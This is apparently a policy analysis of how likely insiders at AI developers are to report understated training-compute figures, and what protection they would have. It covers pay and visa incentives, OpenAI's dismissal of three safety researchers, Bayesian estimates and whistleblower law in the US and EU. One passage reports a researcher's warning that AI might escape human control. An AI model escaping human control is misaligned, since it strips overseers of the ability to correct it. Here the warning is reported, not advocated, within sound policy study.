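Employees of AI developers have more money at stake than most of the people in the 30 cases. Beri and Baker mention a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Much of a senior researcher's pay comes as equity, which may take years to vest and can be hard to sell while the company is private. A report that leads to a fine or delays a stock market listing also costs every colleague who holds equity. The whole group therefore has the same reason to stay quiet, so adding more witnesses stops making it more likely that someone speaks.

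Equity can also give a company power over people who have left. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Employees still sign ordinary confidentiality agreements, which protect real secrets. An engineer who is unsure whether such an agreement allows them to report to a regulator may stay silent.

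Immigration status adds another risk. The American H-1B visa ties a foreign worker to an employer, and a worker who loses the job generally has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. An engineer with rare skills might find a new sponsor easily, but a dispute with the last employer would make it harder. The worker's partner and children may also depend on the visa.

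Loyalty is harder to measure. In at least 47% of the 30 cases, the whistleblower had to overcome social pressure, such as the prospect of losing colleagues' respect. Worry about harming the organisation played a part in only two cases, but people who worried about it more may have stayed silent and so never entered the sample. Beri and Baker expect social pressure to be strong in AI because the field is small and many people in it know each other. This makes being able to change jobs easily less of an advantage, since former colleagues may also work at the next employer.

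In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The signatories asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

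The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks the signatories worried about were not yet regulated. A false compute figure filed with the European Commission is an easier case, since the law now requires an accurate figure. In California and New York, where developers file no figure, an insider may again have trouble saying which rule the company broke.

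Some AI staff have spoken publicly under their own names. Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of work on pre-training there and at OpenAI, and his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). People who work on pre-training are among the best potential witnesses to a false compute figure. But BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes Coxon's concern as the risk that AI might escape human control, and he could give that warning without revealing any internal numbers. Exposing a false compute figure would require numbers and probably documents, so researchers' willingness to warn about AI in general is weak evidence that they would expose one.

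### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

A recent dispute at OpenAI concerned this kind of contact with outsiders. At the start of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. After they published a letter about their dismissal, OpenAI replied that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust, but gave no details of what each person had done (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

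The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure advanced models can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

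Wang's case involved an executive's email. She says she opened it by accident, because of an error by OpenAI's IT staff, and told the company within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three writers help AI whistleblowers and side firmly with the researchers. They also note that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

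Without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, an outsider can't tell which account is right. None of the three is known to have reported a false compute figure, or any other specific breach of the law, so the case is not a direct example of retaliation against a whistleblower. It may still discourage potential whistleblowers. The researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had made staff less willing to speak freely about safety. An engineer who accepts OpenAI's account could also become more cautious, knowing that the company investigates how employees handle sensitive information, which would include job logs.

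Frightening staff is especially effective at preventing reports when only a few people can recognise that a compute figure is understated. If fear halves each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 1% a year, the chance that at least one person reports falls only from 98% to 87% in a group of 200, but from 33% to 18% in a group of 20.

### How far a tip or a silence should change the estimate

Some tips will be mistaken, and some false figures will lead to no tip. A regulator can allow for both with Bayes' rule, which updates a starting probability given new evidence. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 declared figures (5%) are false, that a false figure has a 30% chance of producing a tip, and that an honest one has a 2% chance of producing a mistaken or malicious tip.

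The 50 false figures then produce 15 tips, and the 950 honest ones produce 19. Of the 34 figures that attract a tip, 15 are false, so a tip raises the probability of misreporting from 5% to 44%. Of the 966 figures without a tip, 35 are false, so silence lowers the probability only from 5% to 3.6%.

The numbers are illustrative, but silence remains weak evidence over a wide range of assumptions. Only the chance that a false figure produces a tip varies in the table. The 4% and 14% rows use the earlier estimates of the share of accounting frauds that employees expose. Those estimates may be too low here because they leave out tips that did not expose a fraud.

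| Chance of a tip if the figure is false | Probability of misreporting after a tip | Probability of misreporting after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 14% | 27% | 4.4% |
| 30% | 44% | 3.6% |
| 90% | 70% | 0.5% |

Silence is reassuring only if almost every false figure would produce a tip. Suppose a developer has 200 witnesses and there is an even chance that the whole group would never speak. A silent year then reduces the probability of misreporting to about 2.7%. The simple formula leaves out that possibility, so it gives a 98% chance of a report and a probability of misreporting of 0.1% after a silent year.

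Further years of silence may add little evidence that a reported figure is true. If a false figure had an independent 30% chance of prompting a tip each year, three years without a tip would lower the probability that the figure is false to 1.9%. But if the 30% means that three groups of employees in ten speak within a year and the rest never do, that probability stays close to 3.6% however long the regulator waits.

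How strongly a tip suggests misreporting depends on how often employees mistakenly report honest developers. If the rate of mistaken tips were 10% instead of 2%, a tip would raise the probability of misreporting to only 14%, rather than 44%. If the rate were 0.5%, a tip would raise it to 76%. Mistaken tips could be common, because a busy cluster has many innocent explanations. A vague complaint about the size of the computing bill should therefore raise the probability to only about 14%, while a tip that names the uncounted jobs and explains why they contributed to the model should raise it above 44%.

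Under the original assumptions, a second tip raises the probability from 44% to 92% if it is independent of the first. For example, a cluster operator might report the number of chip-hours, and someone who prepared the filing might report that the calculation left some of them out. If the second person is only repeating what the first said, the probability stays at 44%.

At 44%, a regulator has good reason to ask for the logs but not to accuse anyone. At 3.6%, it has almost as much reason to carry out routine checks as it had before. The regulator can learn more from silence by looking at what else staff report through the same channel. If a developer's staff regularly report small problems and nobody mentions compute, that is mildly reassuring. If they never report anything, they may not know that the channel exists, or may not trust it.

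## Legal protection in California and the rest of the United States

Employees' trust in a reporting channel depends partly on how well the law protects them if their employer retaliates against them for using it. No single federal law protects whistleblowers at private American companies, so protection varies with the state, the person's job and the kind of wrongdoing. California's rules matter most because so many AI developers have their headquarters there.

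A Californian employee who reports a false compute figure and then loses their job has to get past four questions, in this order:

1. Did the false figure break a law, or did the employee have good reason to think so?
2. Does the law protect someone in that employee's position?
3. Did the report go to a recipient the law recognises?
4. What can the employee recover?

A "no" to any of the first three generally defeats the claim, even if the figure really was false.

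### When a false figure breaks Californian law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses compute to decide which developers have duties. Developers do not have to file a compute figure in California, however, so an employee has no false filing to report. Under section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. A planning document that shows this intent can therefore be evidence, from the first day of the run, that the company is a frontier developer.

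The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. Unlike the European guidelines, the section does not mention synthetic data. An insider who includes the compute used to generate such data may therefore reach a total that is correct under the European guidelines but too high under California law.

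Using more than 10^26 operations is legal, and so is keeping the total secret. A developer breaks the law when it fails to meet its duties as a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model (section 22757.12(c)) and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days (section 22757.13(c)). A large frontier developer, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from using its models in-house.

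The same hidden run can therefore be a violation at one company and not at another. A start-up that has trained but not released a model using 2 × 10^26 operations may not have broken the law yet, as long as it has told its safety staff about their rights. A large company in the same position should already have a published framework. If it has one because it acknowledges earlier frontier models, hiding the new run is a violation only if the company also omits something the framework or the act requires, such as a risk assessment.

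A false figure can also make a public statement unlawful. Section 22757.12(e) forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large ones from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A bare claim to have used 9 × 10^25 operations is probably not a statement about catastrophic risk. But a large developer might commit in its framework to run new tests for weapons-related abilities whenever training compute doubles. If it then triples its compute, reports a 50% increase and skips the tests, it has broken its framework, and it makes a false statement if it says that it complied.

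The section has an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that relied on monitoring software with a hidden error might qualify, but probably not if its engineers had pointed out the error. The exception covers only statements, so a developer that publishes no framework because it honestly miscounted its compute can't use it, though the fine depends on how serious the violation is. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from large frontier developers (section 22757.15).

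Employees need only "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation occurred. The belief must be objectively reasonable but may turn out to be wrong, according to *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, a guide by the law firm Work Lawyers. The cluster operator who estimated 2.3–3.8 × 10^26 operations for a run declared at 0.9 × 10^26 should meet that standard. An operator whose estimate is 0.8–1.4 × 10^26 has a weaker case, because the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

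California's protection is weakest for the only compute figure that developers must file, which goes to the European Commission under the EU's AI Act. The Act is neither a state nor a federal statute. If a developer meets all its duties under SB 53 but understates its compute to the Commission, an engineer in San Francisco who reports this would probably have no claim under California's whistleblower statutes, unless the false figure also broke an American law, such as the rules against misleading investors.

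### Who can report, and to whom

California had a general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, long before SB 53 added section 1107.1 for AI safety staff. Section 1102.5 covers employees in every industry, according to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

| | Section 1107.1 | Section 1102.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may report | "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Any employee |
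| What they may report | A violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | A violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule |
| Recipients outside the company | The Attorney General or a federal authority | Any government or law enforcement agency, or a public body holding an inquiry |
| Recipients inside the company | A person with authority over the employee, or a covered employee who can investigate the problem | A person with authority over the employee, or any employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
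| Exception for trade secrets | None in the text | Yes |

Nobody yet knows exactly who counts as a covered employee, and the courts may have to decide. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and a loss of control that injures someone. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that a broad reading would include anyone who works on information security, because they help prevent theft. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that handles catastrophic risks.

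The definition of a covered employee matters less for a false compute figure than for most safety concerns, because any employee can report a violation of the law, while only covered employees can report a danger that breaks no law. Subdivision (j) of section 1107.1, in FindLaw's text, expressly preserves the right of other employees to report violations of SB 53 under the general law. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, describes the act as excluding thousands of low- and mid-level staff. That description is fair for reports of danger, but a finance analyst doesn't have to be a covered employee to report that the company has hidden its frontier status.

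The general law, section 1102.5, is also safer for an employee who may be mistaken about the total. Section 1107.1 restricts only frontier developers. If a safety researcher reports a suspected total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the true total is 0.95 × 10^26, the company may not be a frontier developer and could argue that section 1107.1 never applied to it. Section 1102.5 applies to employers generally, so a reasonable mistake about the total is less likely to leave the employee unprotected.

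Neither section protects a disclosure to a journalist or the public, even when the danger is imminent, as LawAI points out. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that it is also unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". An employee who reports a violation to California's Attorney General avoids most of these doubts, since that office qualifies under both sections.

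Contractors are mostly unprotected. SB 53 covered them until September 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis. The committee notes that the change leaves out third parties such as auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. Section 1102.5 also protects only employees, though a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are legally an employee. Agency workers placed with a developer are in a better position, because section 1102.5(i) treats some "client employers" as employers too.

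### Trade secrets

Much of the evidence that a reported compute figure is false is information developers treat as trade secrets, such as job logs, chip counts and details of the training method. Under section 1102.5(g), the general law does not apply when an employer acts against someone for violating the confidentiality of trade secrets. A developer that dismissed an engineer for giving job logs to the Attorney General would probably rely on this exception. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so the employees it covers have a stronger claim if they hand over documents.

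Federal law also gives some protection against a lawsuit or prosecution for revealing a trade secret. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't may lose the right to extra damages and legal fees if it sues the worker.

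The immunity does not stop an employer from dismissing the whistleblower. An employee could argue that a disclosure that federal law allows can't "violate" confidentiality under section 1102.5(g), but a company's lawyers would dispute this. The immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to obtain the files. European Commission officials are not federal, state or local officials, so an engineer who emails the true compute total to the Commission can't rely on the immunity, even if the email is confidential and accurate.

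A whistleblower can reduce the risk by disclosing less. Telling an investigator to ask for the scheduler records for three specific jobs may be enough if the investigator has the power to demand them, and it reveals much less than handing over a copy.

### The anonymous internal channel

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company (section 1107.1(e)). The company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Such a channel could have helped at Volkswagen, where engineers' objections went to the managers who had approved the software.

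A company that is hiding its frontier status is unlikely to have set up the reporting channel, because doing so would acknowledge that SB 53 applies to it. The channel is more useful at a developer that admits to being a large frontier developer but hides a particular training run or violates its own framework.

Even when a report is anonymous, LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent it, especially if they open the reporting channel only to covered employees. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them to try. For example, if only five people have seen the calculation behind a compute figure and a report quotes that calculation, the company can narrow the suspects to those five.

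An employee may use the channel if they act in good faith, but section 1107.1(a) protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for their belief. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel correctly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under that section if the company punished them.

Outside the company, employees can call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises the external channels for lacking anonymity or confidentiality requirements. But the Assembly committee's analysis describes an existing duty to keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review of a call, though callers have less assurance after that.

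### What an employee can recover

An employee who sues in California has to show that the report was probably a contributing factor in the employer's decision, even if there were other reasons. The employer must then meet a higher standard, showing by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. A company that said it had dismissed someone for mishandling sensitive information, as OpenAI said of its three researchers in October, would have to meet that standard if the employee had also made a protected disclosure.

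An employee who wins under section 1102.5 can get their job back and recover lost pay and damages for emotional distress, according to Work Lawyers. The court can also award legal fees, and punitive damages if the employer acted with malice, oppression or fraud. The employee has three years to sue, or one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

The civil penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and it goes to the employee. LawAI calls this meagre, and it is a hundredth of the maximum fine for breaking SB 53's other rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so any deterrent has to come from lawsuits.

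Luskin criticises section 1107.1 for mentioning legal fees and injunctions but not back pay or damages. LawAI thinks the Labor Code's usual remedies apply. Covered employees who report a violation can avoid this uncertainty by also suing under section 1102.5, because the remedies are cumulative. Someone who reported only a danger faces more uncertainty, but might still be able to bring a traditional wrongful-termination claim, which California courts allow when a dismissal violates public policy.

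Section 1107.1 requires a court to issue an injunction if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer has retaliated, and the developer can't suspend the order by appealing. The court must also consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. For a whistleblower on a work visa, a quick order to restore the job could be worth more than damages several years later.

It is less certain that an employee could recover lost equity. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) describes American case law on unvested shares as unsettled. Senior researchers are paid largely in equity, so the risk of losing it could deter them more than the risk of losing a salary.

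### Four insiders, one false figure

Suppose a large developer in California with no earlier frontier models trains a model with 3.1 × 10^26 operations, tells its staff that the total was 0.9 × 10^26, and releases it without a framework or a transparency report. These omissions violate SB 53, so the answer to the first question is the same for anyone with good evidence of the true total.

**The finance analyst** has the $432 million bill for the run and a rental contract priced at $2 per chip-hour, which should be enough to support a reasonable belief. A company-wide bill might not be enough, because most of the money could have gone on experiments. The analyst is almost certainly not a covered employee but can report to the Attorney General, a manager or an internal investigator under section 1102.5. That section would not protect telling a friend in marketing. If the company retaliates,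 the analyst can seek the full range of remedies, but the company will probably raise trade secrets if the analyst copied the contract.

The infrastructure engineer has the job logs, which are better evidence and more sensitive. The broad reading of "covered employee" might include an engineer who also controls access to the model's weights, but probably not one who only schedules jobs. The engineer can't know which reading a court will choose, so it is safer to assume that only section 1102.5 applies, report to the Attorney General, and describe the logs without handing them over.

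**The cloud provider's technician** does not work for the developer, so section 1107.1 does not protect them. Section 1102.5 may, because it forbids any employer to retaliate and its text does not require the violation to be the employer's own. The technician could report to the Attorney General or to a manager at the cloud provider. Reporting to the developer's compliance team would be riskier, because the section's list of internal recipients seems to mean people at the technician's own workplace. If the developer demanded the technician's removal and the provider agreed, the technician would have a claim against the provider, but a claim against the developer would be much harder to make. A self-employed technician would probably have neither claim.

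**The safety lead** is a covered employee on any reading and has the widest choice of what to report. They can report the missing framework as a violation, or report a danger if they reasonably believe that the hidden model could, for example, give expert help with a biological weapon that kills more than 50 people. But the developer will deny being a frontier developer, so the safety lead may need the engineer's logs or the analyst's bill to show that section 1107.1 applies. If they can't show this, they can still rely on section 1102.5 for reporting a violation, but not for reporting a danger.

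All four would lose these protections if they gave the story only to a newspaper. Any of them who worked in another state could also lose protection, because LawAI interprets the Labor Code as covering only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law.

### The dispute over SB 53's narrow scope

Legislators narrowed the whistleblower provisions between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The San Francisco Public Press found that earlier drafts had covered contractors, board members and corporate officers. Experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom had recommended protecting contractors and third parties, and federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways already do so.

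Critics also object to how serious a danger must be before covered employees can report it. There must be a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. LawAI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that had supported an early draft, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough.

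Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. AI companies were worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and he said that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed special rules for AI. They argued that existing law protected employees who reported illegal conduct, and that illegality was a clear standard, whereas researchers often disagree about what is dangerous.

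The trade groups' argument is fairly convincing for compute, because it is clearer whether a training run passed 10^26 operations than whether a model is dangerous. Section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported a hidden frontier model even if SB 53 had no whistleblower provisions. But the argument does not justify leaving out contractors, who can recognise an illegal omission just as well as employees can.

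Gandhi's concern about trade secrets also applies more strongly to compute reports than to most safety reports, because it is hard to prove a compute total without revealing trade secrets. But SB 53 protects them in other ways. It exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law and requires the Attorney General to consider trade secrets before sharing a report with other parts of government. The legislature could have extended those rules to contractors' reports instead of removing contractors' protection.

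From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary, without names or trade secrets, of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed (section 22757.14(d)). These summaries will provide some official evidence of how covered employees use the law, but they may undercount reports about compute because the requirement doesn't cover reports from analysts and engineers who rely on section 1102.5.

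California's Department of Technology also has to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier developer. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders can verify who meets the definition, which they often can't do now. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers. Requiring developers to file a compute figure with the state would help outsiders, and if the figure were false, insiders would have a specific false statement to report.

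### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally had protections for employees and contractors, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. The 2026 amendment, which brought the act closer to SB 53, removed them. AI workers in New York therefore depend on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than California's general law in some ways. It covers former employees and many individual contractors, and it protects reports of violations of law and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. LawAI notes that the danger can be to a single person.

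Section 740 protects reports to a supervisor or a public body. Before going to a public body, the employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer and give it a chance to correct the problem. This isn't required if the employee reasonably believes that it would lead someone to destroy evidence or otherwise conceal the problem. An engineer who fears that someone will delete the job logs has a good reason to use this exception.

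Remedies include reinstatement, lost pay and a civil penalty of up to $10,000, but the employee must sue within two years. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and until then a developer that hides its frontier status does not violate it. To be protected before that date, a New York employee would need to point to a danger or a violation of another law.

Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report, in good faith, a violation of state or federal law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) names Illinois and New York as states where SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks. If a developer avoided such a framework's duties by understating its compute, its employees could report that as a violation of state law.

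The cloud technician would have less protection in either state than in California. Both laws refer to an activity, policy or practice of the employer, and a hidden training run is the customer's activity. The technician would have to show that the cloud provider took part, for example by helping to disguise the bills.

### When the developer has misled investors

Federal law is most useful when the false figure also misled investors. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. Gitau and colleagues explain that the Department of Labor dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, and that Congress then extended the section to subsidiaries. In 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that it also covers employees of a listed company's contractors. That could help some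 people California law does not cover, such as the staff of an outside firm that monitors a listed developer's cluster.

Section 806 protects reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. The employee can get the job back, along with back pay with interest and compensation for other losses, but must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days. The Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this is available only to people who have reported to the SEC. The SEC also forbids anyone to obstruct such a report, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement.

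The employee must reasonably believe that there was fraud, and a false compute figure isn't always important enough to investors to qualify. California's maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, so investors might not care if a developer hid only the risk of that fine. The risk of a European fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover is more likely to matter to them. Investors may also care about the figure itself. If a company falsely claims to have matched its rivals with a third of their compute, it will seem more efficient than it is, and investors may pay too much for its shares.

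Private developers can also commit securities fraud when they raise money, but section 806 mainly protects people who work for listed companies or their contractors. A private developer's employee in California could instead report the fraud under section 1102.5, which covers reports of violations of federal statutes.

Retaliation can be a federal crime. Gitau and colleagues cite 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), which carries up to ten years in prison for retaliating against someone who gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Violating SB 53 is not a federal offence, but knowingly lying to a federal agency about compute may be, even if no law required the developer to provide the figure.

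A separate statute, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors and subcontractors who report wrongdoing connected with a government contract or grant. It could protect employees of a developer that sells models to the government, but only if the false compute figure related to the contract. Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026) reports that on 30 November the House of Representatives postponed a bipartisan bill on contractor whistleblowers after a quorum objection.

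### Federal bills on AI whistleblowers

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not use confidentiality agreements to remove these rights.

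As written, the bill would do little to protect someone who reports a false compute figure. Gitau and colleagues support it but note that the only legal violations it covers are federal, so a violation of SB 53 would not count. The bill also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger, but only if the employer has failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues worry that a company could carry out a token investigation and claim that it had responded. They recommend removing that condition and adding violations of state AI laws. With both changes, an employee who reported a hidden frontier run would be protected without having to show that the model was dangerous.

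In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote, because Congress always has to pass that bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate's had only got through the Armed Services Committee, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The amendment would take effect only if it stayed in the final bill that both chambers passed and the president signed.

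The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, has its own whistleblower provisions, but Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's bill stronger. All three were still proposals at the start of December 2026, and any that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next one.

Other bills could help whistleblowers indirectly by creating federal rules that a company would break by reporting a false figure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would set up a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. One of them, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit the inputs to developing frontier models. If the government used that power to cap training compute, hiding a run above the cap would violate federal law. Employees in California could then report the violation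 under section 1102.5, and Grassley's bill, if Congress passed it, would protect employees and contractors in every state who reported it.

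## Legal protection in the European Union

European law protects many people whom California's law leaves out, and it covers the only compute figure that developers have to file with a regulator. But it mainly protects people who work in the EU or have a European employment contract, and the engineers who run large training jobs for American developers often do neither.

### How a false compute figure breaks the AI Act

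*Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards for protecting people who report breaches of EU law. It originally covered certain fields, such as financial services, product safety and privacy. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the Directive to infringements of that Act (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This protection began on 2 August 2026 (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026).

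An insider in Europe who reports that a provider gave a false compute figure can usually name the duty that the provider broke. A provider that did not notify the Commission that training passed 10^25 operations broke Article 52. If it notified the Commission but understated the total, the technical documentation that Article 53 requires is probably false too. Giving a false answer to a request from the AI Office is a separate offence, and under Article 101, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the Commission can fine a provider for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

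Article 101 applies to negligent infringements as well as intentional ones, so an insider does not have to show that anyone meant to deceive the regulator. The Directive also treats technically lawful conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of a rule. That could help an engineer who reports that the company relabelled part of a training run as an experiment, when the company's lawyers have found wording in the Commission's guidelines to justify the label.

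### Who has protection, and what they must believe

The Directive protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, trainees, and anyone working under the direction of a contractor or supplier. Former staff and job applicants are also covered. The breach can be at another organisation that the person deals with through work, so a cloud provider's technician can report a developer whose training run they support. A self-employed technician can do the same, though they would probably have no claim in California.

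The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer at work because of the report, and "facilitators", who help someone make it. An operator who explains a utilisation dashboard to a finance analyst could be a facilitator. The Directive counts ending a supplier's contract early as retaliation, and it covers companies the whistleblower works for. A cloud provider that lost a developer's business because its technician had reported the developer might therefore have a claim of its own.

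To be protected, whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it and that it fell within the Directive's scope. They can report a reasonable suspicion, or a breach that is very likely to happen, so an engineer does not have to wait until the company files a false figure. An employee who reports a 20% gap may have mistaken an honest estimate within the Commission's 30% margin for a breach, but they keep their protection if the mistake was reasonable. Someone who knowingly reports false information has no protection and faces penalties under national law.

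Undeclared runs of in-house models are a harder case. Koivula and Koch, who wrote a guide to the Directive for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, think it is unclear whether risks from a model used only inside a company would qualify. An engineer who reported such a run could point out that some lawyers read the AI Act as covering it, which makes it easier to argue that it was reasonable to believe the Act applied.

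### Choosing where to report

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the whistleblower what they are doing about it within three months after that. The 50-worker threshold applies to each legal entity, so a small European subsidiary of a large American company may not need a channel. Companies must open the channel to their own workers, but can choose whether to open it to contractors and suppliers' staff.

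Whistleblowers can report directly to an authority and have the same protection as if they had reported internally first. Governments must still encourage them to report internally first when the company can deal with the problem effectively and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation.

The AI Office is the authority that can act on a false compute figure. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission delegates enforcement to the AI Office. A national authority that received a tip would have to pass it on. Article 6 of the Directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as people who report to national authorities. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but they wrote before the AI Office had its own reporting channel.

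Whistleblowers who go public are also protected, but under stricter conditions than those who report to an authority. They are protected if they first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They can go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little chance of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

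A false compute figure will rarely be an imminent danger, so an engineer would usually have to wait for the AI Office. It is less clear what happens if the AI Office sends the developer one request for information and the engineer then hears nothing more. The engineer would have to argue that this was not "appropriate action", and could lose their protection if the argument failed. Even so, this is more protection than California's statutes offer. Koivula and Koch note that member states have implemented this part of the Directive differently, often making it a last resort.

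### Dismissal, confidentiality and trade secrets

A whistleblower who sues must prove that they made a report and suffered harm, such as dismissal or a poor performance assessment. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had properly justified grounds for its action. The employee therefore has less to prove than in California, which helps most when the employer left no written record of its motive.

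The Directive protects anonymous whistleblowers whose employers later identify them, as long as they met the usual conditions. They first have to prove that the report was theirs, which may be difficult. Keeping the acknowledgement from the reporting channel would help.

Employers cannot rely on a confidentiality agreement to punish a protected report. Under Article 21, people who report in accordance with the Directive have not violated any restriction on disclosure if they reasonably believed the information was necessary to reveal the breach. Article 24 adds that no contract or company policy, including a private arbitration agreement, can waive these rights. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as warning that people who broke confidentiality agreements to report AI Act breaches had no legal protection before August 2026.

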